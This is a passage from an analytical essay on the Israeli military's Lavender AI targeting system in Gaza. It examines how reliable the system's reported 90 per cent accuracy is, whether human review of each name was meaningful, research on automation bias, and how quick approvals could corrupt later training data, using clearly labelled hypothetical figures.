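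A fair test would compare the machine and a grieving soldier with a third method, in which analysts investigate Lavender's suggestions and reject the ones they cannot support. The military says its procedures already require an analyst to examine each suggestion. The sources who defended skipping that step did so to save time, and did not claim that the analysts' review would have made the list less accurate.

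## What changed after the sample check

Lavender's 90 per cent figure holds for one score threshold, one definition of an operative and the data that Israeli intelligence had when its staff checked the sample. It is little guide to people with scores below that threshold, and it stops applying if the definition or the data change. Officers have described changes in the threshold, the definition and the data.

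### Lower thresholds and the demand for targets

B. told Abraham that on a day without enough high-scoring targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He blamed constant pressure: "Bring us more targets." B. is the only source for the lower threshold, and Abraham does not report how far it fell, how often, or who approved it.

Other officers describe a push for more names. One said that when the number of attacks dropped, he added about 1,200 targets to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord". He said that in retrospect this seemed a serious decision, and that senior levels did not make such decisions. He did not say that these people had lower scores, so his account is evidence of the push for more names but not of the lower threshold.

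Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, a summary of the New York Times investigation, says the army also used up its pre-war target bank within days. B. likewise said that his unit finished its targets "very quickly". But another officer, C., said that "the targets never end" and that there were always "another 36,000 waiting". C. may have been counting everyone Lavender had marked, while B. may have meant people with high scores whom the army could find that day. Alternatively, the 36,000 may have resulted from the lower threshold.

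A lower threshold usually means lower precision. Suppose Lavender first marks 15,000 people at 90 per cent precision, and officers then add 22,000 people with lower scores, of whom 60 per cent are operatives.

| | People marked | Operatives | Mistakes | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores | 15,000 | 13,500 | 1,500 | 90% |
| Lower scores | 22,000 | 13,200 | 8,800 | 60% |
| Whole list | 37,000 | 26,700 | 10,300 | 72% |

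The army has nearly doubled the number of operatives on its list, but the number of mistakes is almost seven times as high. An officer who still believed the 90 per cent figure would expect 2,200 mistakes among the added names, but there are 8,800. If he had only lower-scoring people left to attack one day, four in ten of his targets would be mistakes.

The 60 per cent figure is invented, and nobody has reported Lavender's precision at any lower threshold. B. also gave no dates. If the army was already using its lowest threshold when the checkers drew their sample, the 90 per cent figure would include the lowest-rated names, and the list would have been more accurate whenever officers raised the threshold.

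*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions*, an Associated Press investigation (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), quotes the military as saying that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", but reports no military figures to support this. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the military's use of AI was "more about speed than accuracy". B.'s testimony supports RUSI's view of the army's priorities. Determining how much accuracy the army gave up would require error rates at different thresholds.

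### The definition behind the 37,000

The number of people marked also depended on the definition of an operative. B. said this was at times broad enough to include police and civil defence workers. Abraham does not say when the broader definition was used or when the number marked peaked at 37,000. The army may have reached that number under the same conditions as in the sample check, or only after loosening the threshold, the definition or both. Ten per cent of 37,000 is a reasonable estimate of the mistakes only if the conditions were the same.

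Repeating the check could even have hidden the effect of a broader definition. Suppose Lavender marks 20,000 people, 18,000 of them fighters, and the army then decides to count police officers as operatives and adds 4,000 of them to the list. Measured precision would rise from 90 to 92 per cent if checkers used the new definition, but fall to 75 per cent if they kept the old one.

### Identity errors and ageing data

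Israeli intelligence could make a mistake about membership, such as labeling a baker a Hamas fighter when he wasn't one. It could also make a mistake about identity by following the wrong person. If it correctly labeled the baker's brother a fighter, and the brother then gave the baker his phone, the army might bomb the baker.

Phones could cause identity errors both before and after Lavender computed a score. Abraham's sources said the system sometimes marked people who used a phone that had once belonged to an operative. In such a case, the previous owner's calls could raise the new owner's score. B. said that, more often, a real target had passed his phone to someone else. Another source said people also lost their phones, and nobody could fully rely on the "automatic mechanism" that matched numbers to people. An officer therefore depended on automation to judge both who was a militant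 and who had the phone.

Careful checkers could have found mistakes about membership and identified phones that had already changed hands, but they could not have known that a phone would change hands a week after the check.

These errors would build up over time. About five weeks passed between the reported approval of Lavender's lists and the ceasefire of 24 November 2023. If 2 per cent of the marked phones passed to someone outside Hamas each week and nobody updated the records, nearly 10 per cent would have done so after five weeks. Even if Lavender's judgements about membership were still 90 per cent correct, only about 81 per cent of the phones would lead to an operative. An interviewee in *NAZA* gave a 15 per cent margin of error for phone numbers, but that figure is therefore hard to interpret without a date.

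Human Rights Watch argues that a phone is an unreliable proxy for a person in a conflict zone, because people may suddenly have to change numbers or devices. Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, or fewer than one for every two residents. Israel then cut the power lines, and the territory's only power station stopped working for lack of fuel. Families would probably share whichever phone still had charge.

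Abraham's sources acknowledged that the displacement of almost the entire population and the destruction of most homes had impaired the army's ability to rely on its databases and house-locating programs. According to Ynet, six officers told the New York Times that the military's databases sometimes contained outdated information, which increased the risk of mistaking civilians for militants. Some of these data problems may already have affected the sample check, because the evacuation of northern Gaza began about a week before the reported approval, but the check could not have measured the effect of later displacement.

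Checking a person's identity does not show whether they still belong to Hamas, so it cannot correct an outdated judgement about membership. A Washington Post investigation from December 2024 reports that soldiers obtained photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition to compare them with images of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, one person told the newspaper, but some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed that the people were still active members.

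The military also changed how it processed intelligence. Mednick and colleagues found that its use of Microsoft and OpenAI's artificial intelligence was nearly 200 times higher in March 2024 than just before the war, and that it used transcription and translation tools heavily. One intelligence officer said he had seen targeting mistakes caused by faulty machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The military says that an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations. No source reports that Lavender's scores used translated text, but if they did, the model was receiving a different kind of data than it had at the time of the check.

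The ground invasion may also have increased the share of wrongly marked people among those the army found at home, although no source reports this. Once Israeli troops had entered Gaza, many fighters would have been in tunnels or at the front, where they would not set off the home alerts from the Where's Daddy? system. A shopkeeper marked by mistake would still have gone home to his family, or to wherever they were sheltering. Suppose that 90 of 100 marked people are operatives, and that only 30 of the operatives sleep at home, while all ten of the people marked by mistake do. The list is 90 per cent accurate, but a quarter of the people the army finds at home were marked by mistake.

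### Whether the army checked again

Abraham describes only one sample check in his account of how the army generated targets. He once refers to "internal checks" in the plural, which could mean that staff tested Lavender more than once, but he gives no second date or result. B. said that officers at first did checks "to ensure that the machine didn't get confused" but later stopped. Those checks could have given the army a continuing record of Lavender's mistakes if anyone had collected the results.

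The intelligence services audited some of their other software. The Washington Post reports that one audit found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer. The newspaper also reports that leaders worried about the accuracy of the unit's algorithms, but it mentions no audit of Lavender.

Investigating strikes afterwards could also have revealed mistakes, especially about identity, by establishing who had been in the house. But according to Ynet, the New York Times alleged that the military failed to investigate its strikes thoroughly.

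*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a paper on military AI, warns that a model's behaviour may drift when its environment or input data change. It recommends ongoing monitoring, periodic re-testing and careful control over changes to the system.

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes software that compares a system's recent behaviour with a baseline and flags large deviations. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out long tasks with some independence, but the method could be adapted to a scoring system. The army could have counted how many people Lavender marked each day and how many of them were on the police payroll. A sudden jump would have alerted officers to a change before anyone investigated a single name, but analysts would still have had to examine some of the new names to find out whether they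 were mistakes.

The paper also cautions that "aggregate success can mask severe local instability". For Lavender, this is a reason to test different parts of the list separately. Analysts could have drawn 100 names from each band of scores every few weeks, judged them all by the same written definition, and recorded who was using each phone. These are invented results for membership alone:

| Score | Precision in week 3 | Precision in week 8 |
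|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 95% | 85% |
| 80–89 | 85% | 75% |
| 70–79 | Below the threshold | 60% |

Here precision has fallen by ten points in both of the original bands. Lowering the threshold cannot explain that fall, because it only adds people with scores below 80. Older data or changes in how people behave are more likely causes, and the army would need to update its records or retrain the model to restore precision. The 60 per cent in the bottom row results from lowering the threshold, which officers could raise again.

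Samples of 100 are too small to measure minor changes. If 90 of the 100 people were operatives, the 95 per cent confidence interval would be about 83 to 94 per cent. If 60 were, it would be about 50 to 69 per cent, so the analysts could easily have recognised a drop that large.

The military would have had enough staff for these checks. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers worked in the military's target factory around the clock early in the war. Investigating 300 names for five hours each would take 1,500 hours, or five hours per soldier for each round of checks. Not all of these soldiers were analysts, and they were under pressure to find new targets, but each round would take far less work than investigating all 37,000 names.

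Someone would also have needed the authority to act on the results. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) uses a hypothetical targeting system to ask who is responsible for monitoring after deployment, what evidence should trigger retraining, and who must approve the changed model. It finds that US guidance on these questions is scattered across many documents, but that a memorandum from the White House budget office supports both performance standards that new versions must meet before deployment and continued testing on data that resemble real conditions.

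The memorandum covers what the government buys from vendors. A military data science team trained Lavender, so the Israeli army had no outside supplier to impose such terms on, but it could have set the same conditions for its own staff. All three papers appeared after 2023 and none binds Israel, so they are useful for comparison but are not rules that the army broke.

The IDF says the Lavender database is "regularly updated and its data verified". It does not publish how it verifies the data, how often, or with what results. Regular updates could correct many of the phone records, but they would not make up for a lower threshold or a broader definition. Updates can also change people's scores, which is a reason to repeat the accuracy test.

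The military's rule against relying solely on its tools applies "regardless of how accurate they are", so by its account no sample check could have justified adopting Lavender's lists without examining each person. If analysts did examine each person, their decisions would continuously test the system, and the military could calculate what share of Lavender's suggestions they rejected each week and at each score. It has not published any such figures.

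## What human approval of each name consisted of

The Israeli military and Abraham's sources agree that a human approved each target before a strike but disagree about what that person had to find out first.

| Step | The military's account of its rules | The officers' account for junior suspects |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that someone is a militant | An analyst decides, and Lavender cannot be the only basis | Officers had to treat Lavender's marking much like an order |
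| Checking the decision | An authorised intelligence officer approves it | Someone confirmed that the target was male |
| Weighing harm to civilians | A separate assessment for each strike | A fixed limit on civilian deaths |
| Deciding to strike | An operational commander | One source "personally authorized" strikes on hundreds of homes |

That source was one of the intelligence officers Abraham interviewed. The IDF says the intelligence officers who identify targets do not also decide to strike them. The source may have meant that he approved the targets and a commander then ordered the strikes, or the army may not have separated the two jobs.

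B.'s role is also unclear. He called himself "a stamp of approval", which could describe either the analyst or the officer who approves the analyst's work. If he was the approving officer, an analyst might have examined the file first. But Abraham's sources said the male check was the only human supervision the army required before it bombed a junior suspect's home.

The IDF has also described its requirement in different ways. In April 2024, it told +972 that an analyst must carry out "an independent examination" of every target. In its later statement, it mentions analysts "independently examining" suggestions only when describing the Gospel. For Lavender, it just forbids analysts to rely on the database alone.

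A rule against relying on a single source does little unless it also specifies what the other evidence must establish. An officer who approves a name based on a high Lavender score and a recording of a male voice is, strictly speaking, not relying on Lavender alone. The military would presumably reject that reading of the rule, because it also requires the analyst to apply the legal definition of a target, and a male voice is not evidence that someone belongs to an armed group.

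### What the male check could catch

The officers assumed that the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad had no women, so if Lavender marked a woman, it had probably made a mistake. B. described checking by ear and said it "doesn't take a long time" to tell a man's voice from a woman's. He did not say whether he listened to live calls or recordings, and a recording from September would only have shown who was using the phone that month.

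An army that knows a person's name usually knows their sex too, so listening to the voice was probably most useful for finding out who had the phone. An officer who heard a woman on a male operative's phone had a reason to stop the strike. But if the operative had given the phone to his son or brother, the officer would hear a man and approve the strike.

| Person the army might have bombed by mistake | Likely result of the check |
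|---|---|
| Woman whose calls resembled a militant's | Rejected |
| Wife using an operative's phone | Rejected, if hers was the voice on the call |
| Son or brother using an operative's phone | Approved |
| Man with the same name as an operative | Approved |
| Male civil defence worker | Approved |
| Man who had left Hamas | Approved |
| Teenage boy whose voice had broken | Approved |

The number of mistakes the check removed depends on how many of the wrongly marked people were women. If 3,700 of 37,000 names were wrong and half of those were women, the check would remove 1,850 names and raise the list's accuracy from 90 to about 95 per cent. If only a tenth were women, it would remove 370 and raise accuracy to about 91 per cent.

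The lower figure is more likely because Lavender marked people who resembled known operatives. If those operatives were all men, most of the people it marked by mistake would probably be men too, so checking that a target was male would catch few of the mistakes.

Officers could also have checked each person's date of birth. This would have taken a few seconds and identified some of the minors reportedly on the list, if the army considered their inclusion a mistake.

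### Twenty seconds or an hour

B.'s figure of twenty seconds shows how little the army asked him to find out. It isn't evidence that he was careless, because twenty seconds is long enough to recognise a man's voice. B. seems to have seen it the same way, since he said he had "zero added value as a human".

Properly examining every name would have taken far longer. The table assumes 100 analysts who each spend ten hours a day on this work alone.

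| Time per name | Total for 37,000 names | Time for 100 analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | About 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | About 2 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 37 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 185 days |

These totals support the officer's statement to Abraham that the army had no time to incriminate every target, but the army only needed to examine the people it was about to attack. B. spoke of "thousands" killed. If the army attacked 5,000 people from the list, 100 analysts could have spent an hour on each in five ten-hour days.

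B. said he did "dozens" of checks a day, which also raises doubts about the shortage of time. If he did sixty, at 20 seconds each, they took 20 minutes, while a ten-hour shift would have allowed ten minutes for each name. He presumably had other work, including examining the expected harm to civilians, and Abraham does not describe the rest of his day. Even so, the pressure for targets may have mattered as much as the lack of time, because careful reviewers would reject some names, leaving the air force fewer people to attack.

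The officer who defended the lists said the army was willing to accept the machine's margin of error, including the risk of "attacking by mistake", and "to live with it". He defended accepting more wrongful deaths in return for speed, and did not claim that checking that a target was male would find the mistakes.

B.'s defence was that he trusted statistics more than a soldier who had just lost a friend. That is a good reason not to let a grieving soldier draw up the list, but a weaker reason not to let him review it, because a reviewer who can only reject names cannot add an innocent person. If grief makes him approve every name, the result is the same as having no review, and if he rejects even a few for good reasons, he saves lives. He might also reject real militants, but the vengeful soldiers B. was worried about are unlikely to be too lenient.

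### What the Washington Post and the Associated Press found

The Washington Post investigation *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) gives a more varied picture of the checks, based on interviews with more than a dozen people. Three of them said that analysts who added a target to the pre-war target bank had to confirm it with at least two independent sources. Five people said that a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate it.

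Under a rule specific to Lavender, soldiers needed two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to validate a prediction. Two people told the newspaper that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in the Gaza division, poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

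This supports Abraham's account of the male check, although the newspaper's source could be one of his six officers, since all of them are anonymous. The Washington Post also reports that many analysts had to vet recommendations from the Gospel and Lavender, and that this took between three minutes and five hours. Some analysts therefore did much more than B, but the range covers both systems, so the five-hour cases may have been buildings.

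The newspaper does not define "human-derived". The term could mean an informant's report that a man belongs to a rocket squad, which would be independent of his phone records. It could also mean an analyst's conclusion from those records, possibly based on the same calls that produced the high score.

An invented example shows what the army gained and lost by relaxing the rule. Lavender marks 1,000 people, of whom 900 are operatives, 90 are civilian men and ten are women. An independent source confirms only 80 per cent of the operatives, because some have left little trace, and wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the civilians. The sources' mistakes are unrelated.

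| Evidence required | Operatives approved | Civilians approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 |
| A male voice | 900 | 90 |
| One independent source | 720 | 20 |
| Two independent sources | 576 | 4 |

Requiring one source instead of two gives the army 144 more operatives and 16 more civilians. Replacing the one source with the male check gives it another 180 operatives and 70 civilians. One person told the newspaper something similar about the real changes, saying that cutting the work in half was "okay, because it's war", but that the army then "sometimes cut all the work".

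The later approvals may not have made up for a weak first check. The Washington Post reports that the research division's daily intelligence reports did not show senior commanders whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew. These remarks are about intelligence reports in general, but if names from Lavender reached commanders in the same way, a commander could have approved a strike without knowing that the target's identity had been checked only by the sound of his voice.

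In the Associated Press investigation, an intelligence officer said that a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic was attached to several people's profiles. It was an exam list naming at least 1,000 students, whom the system had treated as potential militants. The officer said that the list was the only incriminating evidence in those people's files, and that they could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake. If officers had checked only that each target was male, they would have approved every boy on the list for attack.

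The same officer described a machine translation that confused the grip of a grenade launcher with a payment, because Arabic uses the same word for both. This could have put people who were discussing payments on target lists. The person checking the translation missed the mistake at first, and the officer caught it only because he happened to be there.

Neither mistake is known to have involved Lavender, but both are good evidence that reading the source material can catch errors that no quick check would find. The translation error also weakens the military's assurance that an Arabic speaker reviews translated intelligence, because a reviewer looked at that text and still missed the error.

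Checking takes effort even when the evidence is available. Mednick and colleagues report that a person's profile lists the times of intercepted calls and the people on them, but an officer has to take an extra step to hear the audio or read a translated transcript. Tal Mimran, a former legal officer in the Israeli military, told them that a team of up to 20 people once needed a day or more to review and approve a single airstrike. If 20 people worked ten hours each, that would be 200 hours of work, about as long as 20-second checks on all 37,000 names would take. The comparison is rough because reviewing a strike involves much more than identifying a target.

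### Whether both accounts can be true

Elliott tries to reconcile the accounts by arguing that the military correctly describes the tools' purpose and the intended targeting process, while the officers describe what happened in the war. He hypothesizes that the army built Lavender to help analysts, but that its suggestions replaced analysis under the pressure of October 2023. He also notes that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second review.

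This explains most of the conflict, but someone with authority seems to have permitted the shorter checks, so they were probably not just lapses by hurried officers. The officers described the male check as a protocol. Abraham's sources said the army gave "sweeping approval" to adopt Lavender's lists, and the Washington Post's sources said the army changed its rule to require fewer pieces of corroborating information.

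The IDF may have had a general procedure that required an analyst's examination and a wartime instruction that waived it for junior suspects. It could also have changed its rules later, since its June 2024 statement does not specify which instructions applied in October 2023. Publishing the instructions from that month would settle much of the dispute about the rules, but not about what officers did.

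The checks probably also varied between units. B. could have spent 20 seconds on a name while an analyst elsewhere spent an hour. The claim that humans examined Lavender's suggestions would then be true of only some names, and nobody has published what share.

Elliott supports his hypothesis with the pace of the bombing. The air force said it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. He estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were available at a time, and finds it implausible that they could review so many targets diligently. But by his figures, each lawyer had almost 17 minutes per target, 50 times as long as B. spent on a name. That could be enough for a site the army had already investigated, though probably not for a complicated new case. The calculation also covers only lawyers, so it does not show how long analysts spent deciding who was a militant.

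In a comment below the article, a former military lawyer named Cox argues that not every target file requires a lawyer's review and that scholars should treat anonymous testimony with extreme caution. He thinks it equally reasonable to conclude that the military cares about the law and used technology to comply with it. His point about lawyers is fair, but he offers no evidence about what Israeli analysts did.

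Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) go further than Cox. In a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?*, they write that the early reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect". They cite Dwoskin's Washington Post investigation, which partly supports them because the shortest vetting time it gives is three minutes. But it also reports attacks with no corroboration and periods when it was enough that the target was male, which are hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

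### Whether a longer check would have been independent

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It does not fully explain why B. spent 20 seconds on each name, because the protocol he was following did not require him to question the machine. It is more useful to ask what would have happened under the procedure the military describes, in which an analyst studies the evidence but knows that Lavender has marked the person.

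In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point on a related task. The cadets looked at ten images of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and decided whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, some of it wrong, and could change their answers. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had also attended university.

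Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but the ratio is similar. Whether the advice came from a machine or a human made almost no difference to the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated, and suggest that military education may help.

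Skill may explain some of the difference. In the practice round, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52 per cent, so the cadets had less reason to change their minds. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports that, in the earlier experiment with the public, people who got every practice image wrong changed their answers more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. The two groups also took the test three years apart, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025.

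The researchers described some advisers to the cadets as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time for the tested advisers and 4.6 per cent for the others. Trusting a tested adviser more is sensible if the testing was good. Israeli officers had been told that Lavender was 90 per cent accurate, and if the sample check overstated its accuracy, officers who responded like the cadets would have trusted it too much.

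The cadets also had an advantage over Lavender's reviewers because they formed their own opinion before seeing the advice. An Israeli analyst who opened a file because Lavender had marked someone already knew how the system had classified that person. Mixing in unmarked people and hiding the scores would have helped here, as well as in the sample check.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which Lyell and Coiera report that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. B.'s account fits this finding, since he said officers cut back their checks after realising that Lavender was "getting it right" most of the time.

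A simulation closer to targeting produced worse results than the aircraft test. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in uncertain images, with advice from a robot. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though its disagreement was random and so gave no information about the target.

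Studies of people doing their own jobs are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task. All four of the others used experts on tasks that suited their work, and studies that found bias under similar conditions found a much weaker effect. The survey suggests that much of the bias is caused by a lack of incentive to review the advice properly.

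Intelligence analysts are experts with a realistic task, so by this evidence they should be fairly good at resisting a machine's mistakes. But they had an incentive to approve names, because commanders were demanding targets and an analyst who rejected a name had one fewer to offer. Mimran told the Associated Press that some people "might be afraid to go against the machine" and turn out to be wrong. An intelligence officer worried that soldiers younger than 20 would jump to conclusions when they had to find targets quickly.

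*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical dilemmas, also found that participants often doubted a computer could understand morality. None of those advised by the robot mentioned following it blindly, but people may not notice how much advice has influenced them. A computer's morals are also easier to distrust than its claim that a stranger's phone records match those of known militants, which an analyst can't judge by intuition.

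People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, did not believe it.

One intelligence reservist's account suggests that removing Lavender would not by itself have restored careful checks. The reservist, whom the London Review of Books calls David, said that his surveillance unit became a targeting unit when the war began. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations, but the army now saw them as viable targets. "They wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards," he said. He does not attribute his unit's lists to Lavender.

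### What the approvals would teach a model

According to The Jerusalem Post, Col. Yoav said officers' feedback helped improve the tool his unit used in May 2021. The Washington Post dates Lavender's development to 2020, which makes it more likely that Yoav's tool was Lavender or an early version of it. No published account says that the army used the 2023 approvals as training data.

If the model was trained on officers' approvals and rejections, it would have learned very little from them. In the earlier example of 1,000 marked people, an officer who checks only that each person is male approves 990 and rejects the ten women. The approved group contains 900 operatives and 90 civilian men, all labeled as correct identifications. A model trained on these labels could learn to give lower scores to people who communicate as women do, but the labels would not help it distinguish the 90 civilian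 men from the operatives.

Now suppose analysts investigate the same 1,000 people and recognise 70 of the 90 civilian men. Those 70 would be among the most useful training examples, because they are civilians who are hard for the model to distinguish from militants. They might include aid workers with many contacts, or men who had been given a fighter's old phone number. Once developers labelled them correctly, the model could learn how they differ from militants.

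Quick approvals would also make the system look more accurate than it was. The officer in the example approved 99 per cent of the names, although only 90 per cent were operatives. A developer who treated his approvals as correct answers would conclude that Lavender was wrong about 1 per cent of the people it named, when it was wrong about 10 per cent.

Adding the approved names to the seed list could carry errors into later versions of the model. Suppose the original list had 3,000 names, of which 150 were wrong, and the army added 9,900 approved names, including 900 civilian men. The share of wrong names would rise from 5 to about 8 per cent, and the model would have chosen more than three-quarters of the names on the list. The next version would give higher scores to people who resembled the 900 civilians, and a check that each person was male would approve most of them too.

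Asking the same officers to label people without Lavender's help might not fully solve the problem. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same mistakes after it was taken away, and carried the bias over to ambiguous cases. Officers who had spent weeks approving Lavender's suggestions could similarly have come to associate the same traits with militants as Lavender did, though nobody has tested this.

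The army could have avoided much of this by recording what each officer had checked. Developers could then have discarded approvals based only on hearing a man's voice and kept those based on an informant's report or a captured document. Neither the military nor any of the officers has said whether the army kept such records.
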